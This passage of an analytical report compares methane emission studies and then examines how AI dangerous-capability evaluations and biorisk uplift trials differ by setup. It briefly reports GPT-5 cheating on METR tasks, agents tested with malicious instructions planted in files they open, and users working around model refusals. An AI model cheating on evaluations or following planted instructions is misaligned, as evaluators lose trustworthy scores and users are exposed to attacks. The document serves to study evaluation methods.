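| MacKay and colleagues | Areas with 70% of onshore output | 1.6% of gross production | About five times as high |
| Estrada and colleagues | National, whole supply chain | 2.3% falling to 1.9% of dry production | 64% higher |

Some production figures in the third column are gross and others are dry. Gross production is all the gas that comes out of the ground, including gas that companies reinject or burn on site. Dry production is what remains after processing. It is smaller, so the same emissions give a higher percentage. The 2.3% from Estrada would therefore be somewhat lower than the 2.3% from Alvarez if both were calculated from gross production.

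Both teams found that official figures were too low, though they had different backers. MethaneAIR was the forerunner of the MethaneSAT project, which EDF set up with much of the funding coming from charitable foundations. ExxonMobil supported Estrada's research and employs one of its co-authors.

### Five times or 64% more

MacKay and colleagues found emissions about five times the EPA's figure, while Estrada and colleagues found 1.64 times (the last two rows of the table). Most of the difference comes from where the EPA's inventory places its emissions.

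MacKay's team compared its results with the EPA inventory's estimates for the same areas. The inventory placed only 21% of onshore oil and gas emissions in these areas, though they had 70% of the production. The table below combines the two studies, with emissions in millions of tonnes of methane a year.

| | EPA inventory | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Areas that MacKay's team surveyed | 1.6 | 7.9 |
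| Rest of the country | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Total | 7.7 | 12.5 |

The 7.9 is MacKay's result, the 12.5 is Estrada's, and the 4.6 is the difference. The subtraction is only approximate because it mixes years and methods, but it shows that both findings can be true. In the productive basins the EPA's figure was about a fifth of the measured one, while elsewhere it may have been too high. MacKay and colleagues suggest this is likely because the agency applies average emission factors to basins that differ. For instance, an average per well overestimates emissions from regions with many small wells and underestimates them from regions with a few very productive ones.

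The 64% figure is the relevant one for a national footprint, but the fivefold gap matters more for judging whether the inventory can guide policy in a particular basin.

The new methods also disagree in some basins. Their estimates are roughly consistent for the Permian, the country's largest oil field, where Estrada's figure works out at about 310 tonnes of methane an hour, MacKay's highest basin total is 314, and Williams and colleagues estimated 408 from the MethaneSAT satellite, with a range of 303 to 516. But Estrada and colleagues put losses in the Uinta and Piceance at 1.7%, whereas MacKay and colleagues found more than 7% in each. The difference in production figures is much too small to explain this gap. The few hours of flights may have fallen on an unusual day, or the satellite estimate may have stayed too close to the EPA's prior. Only repeated flights could resolve the disagreement.

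### The 2011 range in hindsight

Howarth and colleagues were right that official figures understated methane from oil and gas. Measurements from the ground, aircraft and satellites all support this, and no single faulty factor or instrument could explain the discrepancy. But the missing methane came mostly from ordinary equipment and malfunctions, at both conventional and shale wells, rather than from completing fractured wells, which the 2011 paper had emphasized most. The EPA's figure for those completions was far above what Allen's team measured.

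The size of the 2011 estimate has held up less well. Howarth and colleagues put methane losses from shale gas at 3.6% to 7.9%, and every national average since has been below 3.6%. At the rates in the table, gas-fired electricity still has a climate advantage over coal on both a 20-year and a 100-year horizon.

This comparison is not quite fair, because the national averages cover conventional gas as well as shale gas. About half of American gas came from shale in 2015. Applying the 2011 paper's lowest rates, 3.6% for shale and 1.7% for conventional gas, to that mix gives about 2.65%, only a little above Alvarez's 2.3%. The upper ends of the two ranges give almost 7%, far above any national measurement.

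Without completion losses, the 2011 estimate for shale gas falls to the conventional range of 1.7% to 6.0%, which includes 2.3%. Measurements of individual shale fields also fit the estimate. Estrada and colleagues found losses of 0.7% in the Haynesville and 0.8% in the Appalachian basin, mostly from production. The 2011 paper's figures for all losses before the pipeline, excluding completions, run from 0.3% to about 2.4%. The lower part of its estimate for routine losses therefore agrees with later measurements, but the upper part looks too high.

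Nobody can now measure the completion losses of 2011. Companies have since changed how they complete wells, partly because federal rules required them to capture the gas, so a low reading today is compatible with heavy venting then. The loss rates also aren't directly comparable, because the 2011 paper divided losses by a well's lifetime production, while the later studies divided a year's emissions by that year's production. The evidence from Allen's team suggests that routine venting of all completion gas was unlikely by 2013, at least among companies willing to give researchers access, but it can't show what the other companies had been doing two years earlier.

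In *A Bridge to Nowhere* (2014), Howarth reviewed the new measurements and concluded that his 2011 estimates for both shale and conventional gas had held up well. He gave more weight to studies of methane in the air than to Allen's work, which he thought showed the industry at its best. His doubt about Allen's sample was reasonable, but a year later the Barnett campaign, which did not depend on companies' choice of sites in the same way, found a loss of 1.5%.

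In 2019 Howarth made a broader argument from carbon isotopes, the lighter and heavier forms of carbon whose proportions vary between sources of methane. Methane in the atmosphere had been rising since about 2008 and its carbon had been getting lighter, which most researchers took as a sign of emissions from wetlands and cattle. Howarth argued that the carbon in shale gas was also light, and that North American shale could account for about a third of the increase. Milkov and colleagues (2020) replied with data from more than 1,600 shale gas samples, whose carbon was heavier than he had assumed, so more shale gas in the air would have made the carbon in atmospheric methane heavier.

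Howarth's figures have also come down. In a 2024 paper on liquefied natural gas exports, he used a loss of 2.8% from the well to the liquefaction plant. The lowest 2011 figure for shale gas, excluding local distribution pipes, was about 3.25%.

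## Why evaluators of the same AI model get different answers

MacKay's and Estrada's methane results differed largely because the two teams covered different areas. Similarly, two competent evaluators can get very different scores for the same AI model, because a score depends on how they ran the test as well as on the model.

Most tests for dangerous capabilities measure the share of tasks the model completed. At least eight choices affect that share or what it means.

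| Choice | How it moves the result | Can an analyst adjust for it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Versions from different points in training differ in ability | No, someone has to test the right version |
| Safeguards | Refusals count as failures, so safeguards lower the score | Barely: the records show refusals, but not what the model could have done |
| Tools and prompts | Good ones raise the score, sometimes enormously | No |
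| Computing budget | A larger one raises the score until the model stops making progress | Downwards only |
| Number of attempts | More attempts raise the share of tasks solved at least once | Yes, up to the number made, if the results of each attempt survive |
| Task set | Harder or less familiar tasks lower the score | Only by comparing tasks that both tests used |
| Grading | Stricter rules lower the score | Yes, by grading the saved transcripts again |
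| Human baseline | Changes what the score means | Partly, if the human results are available |

Heath and colleagues could adjust the shale gas studies with arithmetic, such as replacing one global warming potential with another. But no known factor converts the score an AI model gets without a debugger into the score it would get with one. Evaluators have to rerun the test, which requires access to the model.

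It can even be unclear which version of a model was tested, because developers often test versions still in training. For example, Anthropic ran biological weapons evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on different versions from the one it released, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary of the launch.

Safeguards can make a model score far below its ability. If a model can do 60% of the tasks but refuses half of all requests at random, it scores 30%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that some developers have published only results obtained with safeguards on. Such results make a model look less dangerous than it would be once users found a way around its refusals.

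### Fifty tries at the same task

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task each time it tries. The chance that it fails fifty times in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

An evaluator who allows one try will probably record a failure, and one who allows fifty will probably record a success.

This assumes that the tries are independent and that each has the same 5% chance of success, which an average score of 5% across many tasks doesn't show. With 100 tasks, the model might have a 5% chance at each, in which case it would solve about 92 of them within fifty tries. Or it might always solve the same five and never the other 95, in which case extra tries would add nothing. The average score is 5% in both cases, so evaluators need to publish results for each task.

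Success on any try is the relevant measure when a user can recognise a success and can easily try again after a failure. Both are often true of someone writing a software exploit, since the exploit either works or doesn't and another try takes little effort. The single-try score is more relevant if a failure sets off an alarm or uses up scarce materials, or if the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one, as a novice often can't with laboratory instructions.

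Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes this plan and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI later gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Google DeepMind also allowed only one attempt at first, and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. It then recalculated the score with multiple attempts and got about 0.72.

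### Two large gaps

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, created RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks. According to Stein-Perlman, METR got 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, while Anthropic got 0.21. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test. The gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7.

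Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He allowed that there might be a good reason for that, but complained that the company hadn't explained. The gap shows that the setup matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which part of the setup made the difference.

These scores are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which uses METR's published logs, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 0.97. It counts each run as a pass or a fail, whereas the earlier scores were on a graded scale, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly even though they cover the same seven tasks.

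The cause of the other gap is clearer. Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, ran the tests with a redesigned agent, the software through which a model works on a task. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on tests of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on tests of harder memory flaws.

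Glazunov and Brand still thought that such tools had to improve substantially before they could have much impact. Stein-Perlman also accepts that Meta's model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. He objects to Meta using the model's low scores to rule them out, because better elicitation showed that the scores could not support that conclusion.

### Government institutes run the same tests

Government institutes have since studied the effects of individual settings. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. The aim was to learn about testing methods, and the report doesn't name the models. Three members, including the Commission's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI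 Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

Model E attempted hacking puzzles from two public sets, Intercode and the harder Cybench. It used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. Doubling the limit barely changed its success rate, because the model was mostly repeating itself. In 55% of all its runs, it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. A model that keeps making progress could use the extra tokens, so evaluators have to check whether a higher limit helps each new model.

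Prompts that should have helped the models made them slightly worse. On Intercode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% with the basic prompt to 62.0% with one that told it to reason step by step. Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% when the prompt also included a worked example. Anthropic had listed the lack of step-by-step reasoning as a shortcoming of some of its own evaluations. That may have been right for its models, but step-by-step prompting doesn't help every model on every test.

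The testers also removed one of the two main tools for running commands, but left the underlying programs installed. Success rates fell somewhat. The models mostly found ways around the problem, but needed many more tokens to do so. Model F used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode without its Python tool. A difference this large may not be visible when a score is reported without the token budget.

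The same model often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. This happened on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks for Model F and on 39 for Model E. Model F's average success rate was 56.5%. If it succeeded on half of its attempts at those 45 tasks, an assumption made only for illustration, it solved about 85% of all the tasks at least once.

Some failures may have had little to do with the models' abilities. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts flagged missing, corrupted or wrongly formatted files in about half of the runs. It also flagged failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in very few of the easy ones. Those tasks may have been hard because they needed a connection that the test environment didn't provide, or the models may have looked for help online only when they were stuck. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find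 out.

No prompt change moved a score by more than six percentage points, compared with 95 points in the buffer overflow tests. One likely reason is that Glazunov and Brand redesigned the whole agent, while the institutes mostly varied one setting at a time.

### Who decides whether the model passed

The institutes also tested, in nine languages, whether agents would help with fraud or leak sensitive information. Two other AI models and human annotators graded the results. In some tests, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a malicious instruction. An agent failed if it carried out that instruction, but also if it refused the whole task. That is reasonable for a test of whether agents are both safe and useful, but a grader interested only in harm would have passed the same refusal.

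The annotators could see the AI graders' verdicts while making their own, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if the annotators had graded blind.

The Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026) followed up with a joint test of whether agents leak data during routine work. They noted that human and automated graders may disagree because they interpret a task and its context differently. One grader may mark a sentence as a leak that another accepts as a normal part of the job.

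Cheating by models is also a problem for graders. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). An evaluator who checks only the final output may count these runs as successes.

### Human time as a unit of measurement

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which depends on a human baseline for its units. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task, then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Such a curve can be written as

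chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too. But the time that horizons take to double doesn't change, because the same factor applies to every model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) confirmed this with METR's data. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, a possible bias that remains untested.

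A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

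The choice of tasks matters most where there are few of them. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and suggests that a developer could raise a model's time horizon by training it on such contests. METR has since added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks it removed or updated were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

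### Harder to measure

Capable models soon solved nearly everything in even the larger set, so the test could show that they were at least fairly capable, but not how much more they could do. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

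METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

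Some of the other new tasks have no answer key. According to Newsroom America, one required models to design evaluations for METR's own use, and METR staff judged none of the results useful. They still saw progress, with newer models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but their scores depend on the graders' judgment, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

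OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, METR's trend implies time horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR figures are extrapolated from another index of AI capability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the direction agrees with OpenAI's report. The measures cover different kinds of work, so a reader has to decide which kind matters for the danger in question.

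Better tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

### How far harmonization could go

Good records allow some harmonization. If a model tried a task n times and succeeded c times, an analyst can estimate its chance of at least one success in a smaller number of tries, k:

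estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. If a model succeeds in two of ten tries, its estimated chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252, or 78%. An evaluator who made ten tries can therefore compare results with one who made five by using the five-try estimate.

Seah and colleagues similarly used records of long runs to simulate runs with smaller budgets. Neither method works well for estimating results with more tries or larger budgets, because five tries can't reveal much about success rates over a hundred. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could recalculate time horizons because METR publishes its data, but no record shows what a model would have done with better tools.

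Even new runs with identical settings would favour one model over another, because models do best at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). In the institutes' tests, Model F did best at 0.55 and Model E at around 0.85 to 1.0. A fairer standard would set a fixed budget and let each evaluator find the best settings within it, but the score would then depend partly on the evaluator's skill.

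The right common basis also depends on the purpose. Ranking models requires testing them all under the same conditions, and modest elicitation is enough, but judging whether a model could be dangerous requires the strongest elicitation available. Adjusting METR's and Anthropic's RE-Bench scores to match the weaker setup would have made them comparable, but it would have discarded the evidence that the model could do better.

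### What developers publish and what they withhold

Explaining why two evaluators got different answers requires knowing how each ran the test. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed after consulting 23 experts, sets out what developers should report about question sets and similar tests of a model's chemical and biological weapons capabilities, including the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty. Developers should also describe how graders worked and how often they agreed, who was in the human comparison group, and what result would have changed the conclusion. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can still meet the standard if the developer describes it fully.

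McCaslin and colleagues found that reports often left out basic details of their methods. Some claimed that a model performed above the human average without specifying which humans. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a published biology test that it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Such a change can improve a test, but outsiders can't compare the results with those of other models unless the developer documents the change well.

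Stein-Perlman thought the worst omission in the 2025 reports was how developers got from test scores to conclusions about danger. One OpenAI system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI didn't state what score would indicate danger. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three simulated networks and reported only that it achieved "generally higher performance" than an earlier model, which had already broken into two of them. One reader replied that failing to draw out a model's full abilities in testing matters less than it seems, because the tests leave out abilities that real work needs, such as long-term memory. If so, high scores overstate the danger, but a developer relying on that argument should make it in its report.

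Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a weapons test could help someone misuse a model. Staff also write these reports under commercial deadlines, and extra runs and human baselines cost money. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which would then provide a statement for the published report. They expect clear templates to save time. Stein-Perlman concedes that better elicitation is costly but thinks that publishing results and explaining them should be easy. That seems right for most of the missing items. The number of attempts, for example, is easy to report and would hardly help anyone build a weapon.

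Developers also keep evidence secret because of competition, and templates can't remove that reason. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed that it had relied on redacted evidence and described what it could of that evidence.

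An outside body can vouch for facts, such as the number of attempts or whether the safeguards were off, more easily than for an interpretation. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see that evidence can't judge whether they would have chosen the same one.

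## Biological risk: question sets against trials with people

Most evidence on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon comes from question sets, which work rather like emission factors. The evaluator measures a model's score because it is convenient to measure, and assumes that it indicates what a person could do with the model's help. In the summer of 2025, researchers tested this assumption by giving 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory work, about half of them with AI models and half with only the internet. The models had already outscored most experts on written questions, but the novices who used them were no more likely than the others to complete the main set of tasks.

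### Scores above the experts

One of the hardest question sets is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built it with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT and a Brazilian university (Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, April 2025). Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts, according to an essay by a co-author of the laboratory trial (METR, 2026).

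The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got similar results with its own private questions. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, biologists with PhDs scored 38% on open-ended questions, and the best models scored up to about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%.

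Ho and Berg consider a low score on such a test reassuring but a high one ambiguous, because question sets leave out much of the real work. By mid-2025, models were close to the top score on most public sets. A test by the research organisation RAND suggests that plain questions overstate the models' ability. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that many models scored near 80% when asked which biological software suited a given function, but that every model did worse when the questions described a realistic scenario.

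Developers have since made their tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy images in scientific papers may hide the ambiguity scientists face every day. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two more tests from that November. In one, the model predicted which hypotheses 21 unpublished experimental results would support. In the other, it carried out simulated laboratory work. These tests are harder to pass by recalling a textbook, but they still test the model alone.

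### Plans on paper

In a planning study, people write a plan with or without a model, and graders score it. Two early studies, published at the start of 2024, tested models from 2023. RAND compared plans by 36 people with varying expertise. One model slightly raised the scores and another slightly lowered them, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. The studies also differed in elicitation. OpenAI supplied a version of its model that refused less, while RAND's participants used public models and ran into refusals.

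Developers then began to report their own trials in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these trials had only 8 to 10 participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also criticises developers' trials for missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

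Even the threshold for concern could be unclear. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it counted a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg pointed out that this group had scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%. Anthropic's report didn't give the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, no model could have crossed the threshold.

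Later trials found larger effects than the 2024 studies. Biologists with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, similar experts scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference, though the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. The tasks and scoring varied between trials, so the figures don't form a trend, but by 2026 planning studies had begun to find an effect.

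### Three studies of novices

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, gave 57 novices computer-based questions and coding tasks from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AISI had non-experts write instructions for a virology experiment, and AI graders scored the instructions for feasibility. AISI checked some of these scores by having people carry out the instructions in a laboratory.

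Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the third study in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compares 77 people who used AI models and the internet with 76 who had only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together represent making a virus from scratch: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off.

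| | Computer tasks | Written instructions | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | Non-experts | 153 novices |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only | Internet only |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Released by October 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Success without and with AI | About 5% and 17% | – | 6.6% and 5.2% |
| Effect of AI | Odds 4.16 times as high | Odds 4.7 times as high | Chance 0.79 times as high |
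| Confidence interval | 2.63–6.87 | 2.8–7.9 | 0.24–2.62 |

The first two effects are ratios of odds (successes divided by failures), which make the improvement look bigger than ratios of success rates would. Going from 5% to 17% makes success about 3.4 times as likely. The difference between the two ratios grows when success is more common. If 20% of AISI's internet-only group had written feasible instructions, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, only 2.7 times the internet-only rate.

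The computer study measured something close to the models' own scores. Participants could submit a model's answer, and the style of their responses suggests that many did. They often made the answer worse. On one molecular biology set, the best model alone scored 49%, novices with AI 25% and experts without AI 33%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI raised the novices' score from 5% to 28%, above the experts' 22%. AI brought no gain on a long virology task. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper for that task, which they think left less for the models to add. Ten of the 57 participants did most of the work on six of the eight sets, so the results reflect fewer people than the total suggests.

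Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence that the safeguards failed, because participants may not have mentioned refusals, and many of their questions may never have triggered one.

The laboratory result surprised forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions of it from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

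Other measures in the trial leaned towards a benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall result as a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant.

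Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered main outcome.

An earlier laboratory pilot with ten novices, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025, also found a positive effect that wasn't statistically significant. AISI reports from its own laboratory studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. This result is more worrying, but AISI gives no figures for it. Persistence may also explain the link with use, because persistent people probably ask more questions and would have done better anyway. In Active Site's trial, heavier users of AI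 were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task.

### What 153 people could detect

Nine people in the laboratory trial completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI.

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% with it, and that each group has 75 people. The expected result is about four successes against seven or eight. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

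√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 75] = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 8.4 points. The true difference is only 5 points, so the trial finds a significant effect only if chance adds more than 3.4 points. That happens about 21% of the time (the trial's power), so about four out of five such trials would miss a real doubling.

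The usual target is a power of 80%, and the number of people it requires in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The 0.84 comes from the 80% power target. The trial would need about 860 people in all, more than five times the number who took part. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

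| True success rates | Power with 75 per group | Needed per group for 80% power | Needed per group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 21% | 430 | 715 |
| 5% and 15% | 54% | 137 | 227 |
| 5% and 25% | 95% | 46 | 76 |

Hong and colleagues calculated a power of 36% for a doubling of the odds. Their figure is higher than 21% mostly because they used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and so needs a smaller one to reach significance. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which 75 people per group would have given 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had expected from pilot tests.

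The trial looks better in the bottom row of the table because it was about the right size to detect a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use for an effect of concern. They also recommend that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the effect is small enough to dismiss, rather than take the result as reassurance. The interval for the main outcome has an upper end of 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase for these people, models and tasks, but poor evidence against a doubling. It gives some reassurance to readers who worry only about very large effects, but the question remains open for those who think a doubling would matter.

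Parry and colleagues' forecasters seem to have treated the result as modest evidence. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% before they saw it. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but by then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so they did not converge independently.

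### Unskilled hands or bad advice

One explanation for the gap between the question sets and the laboratory is that biology depends on physical skill. Some tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words), such as how to handle cells without contaminating them, comes only from practice. If this is the main barrier, a model's knowledge is little help to a novice, and question scores overstate the danger. Ho and Berg noted in 2025 that the developers' tests were mostly text-based and so did little to answer this objection.

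Participants' views give it some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

A later analysis suggests that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Many of the 56 people recorded as asking for the right materials had also asked for wrong ones, and some then used those. In their last attempts, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of those with a workable plan but 21% of the 56. The original records, which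 counted all 56, had suggested that most of them failed at the bench.

Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 a workable one. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose the wrong materials may also be worse at the bench. Still, it suggests that a model that gave better advice could have roughly doubled the success rate on this task without improving anyone's bench skills.

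Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Their analysis covers only one of the three core tasks and doesn't show how often the internet-only group had an unworkable plan. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, so the models may have failed to prevent mistakes that novices would have made anyway. SecureBio, which worked on the analysis with RAND, also argues publicly that AI could assist biological misuse.

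Other SecureBio scientists question how much of a barrier physical skill is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that tacit knowledge includes both basic manual techniques, which take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, and the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They think that people who rely on inexperience as a defence confuse the first with the second. The cell task supports their view, because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it. Researchers had expected it to be hard because people usually learn its techniques from a mentor.

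Lack of physical skill was probably a barrier, but a smaller one than the headline result suggested. More than half of the people with a workable plan for the DNA task still failed, and better written guidance may not fix that. But the trial doesn't support attributing the whole gap between question scores and laboratory results to a lack of physical skill.

### Superseded models and willing volunteers

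According to METR, developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, so participants had little time to use it. Hong and colleagues published their results the following February, and Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis appeared in November 2026, more than a year after the trial ended. A developer, by contrast, often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

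The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between METR's estimates for two well-known question sets, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Staff time was a bigger obstacle than money, since four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. METR's essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the question sets that developers apply to each model in between. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formal version, in which analysts use past trials to estimate how much uplift goes with a given set of question scores, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores. This would require many comparable trials, and so far only one large trial has been run in a laboratory.

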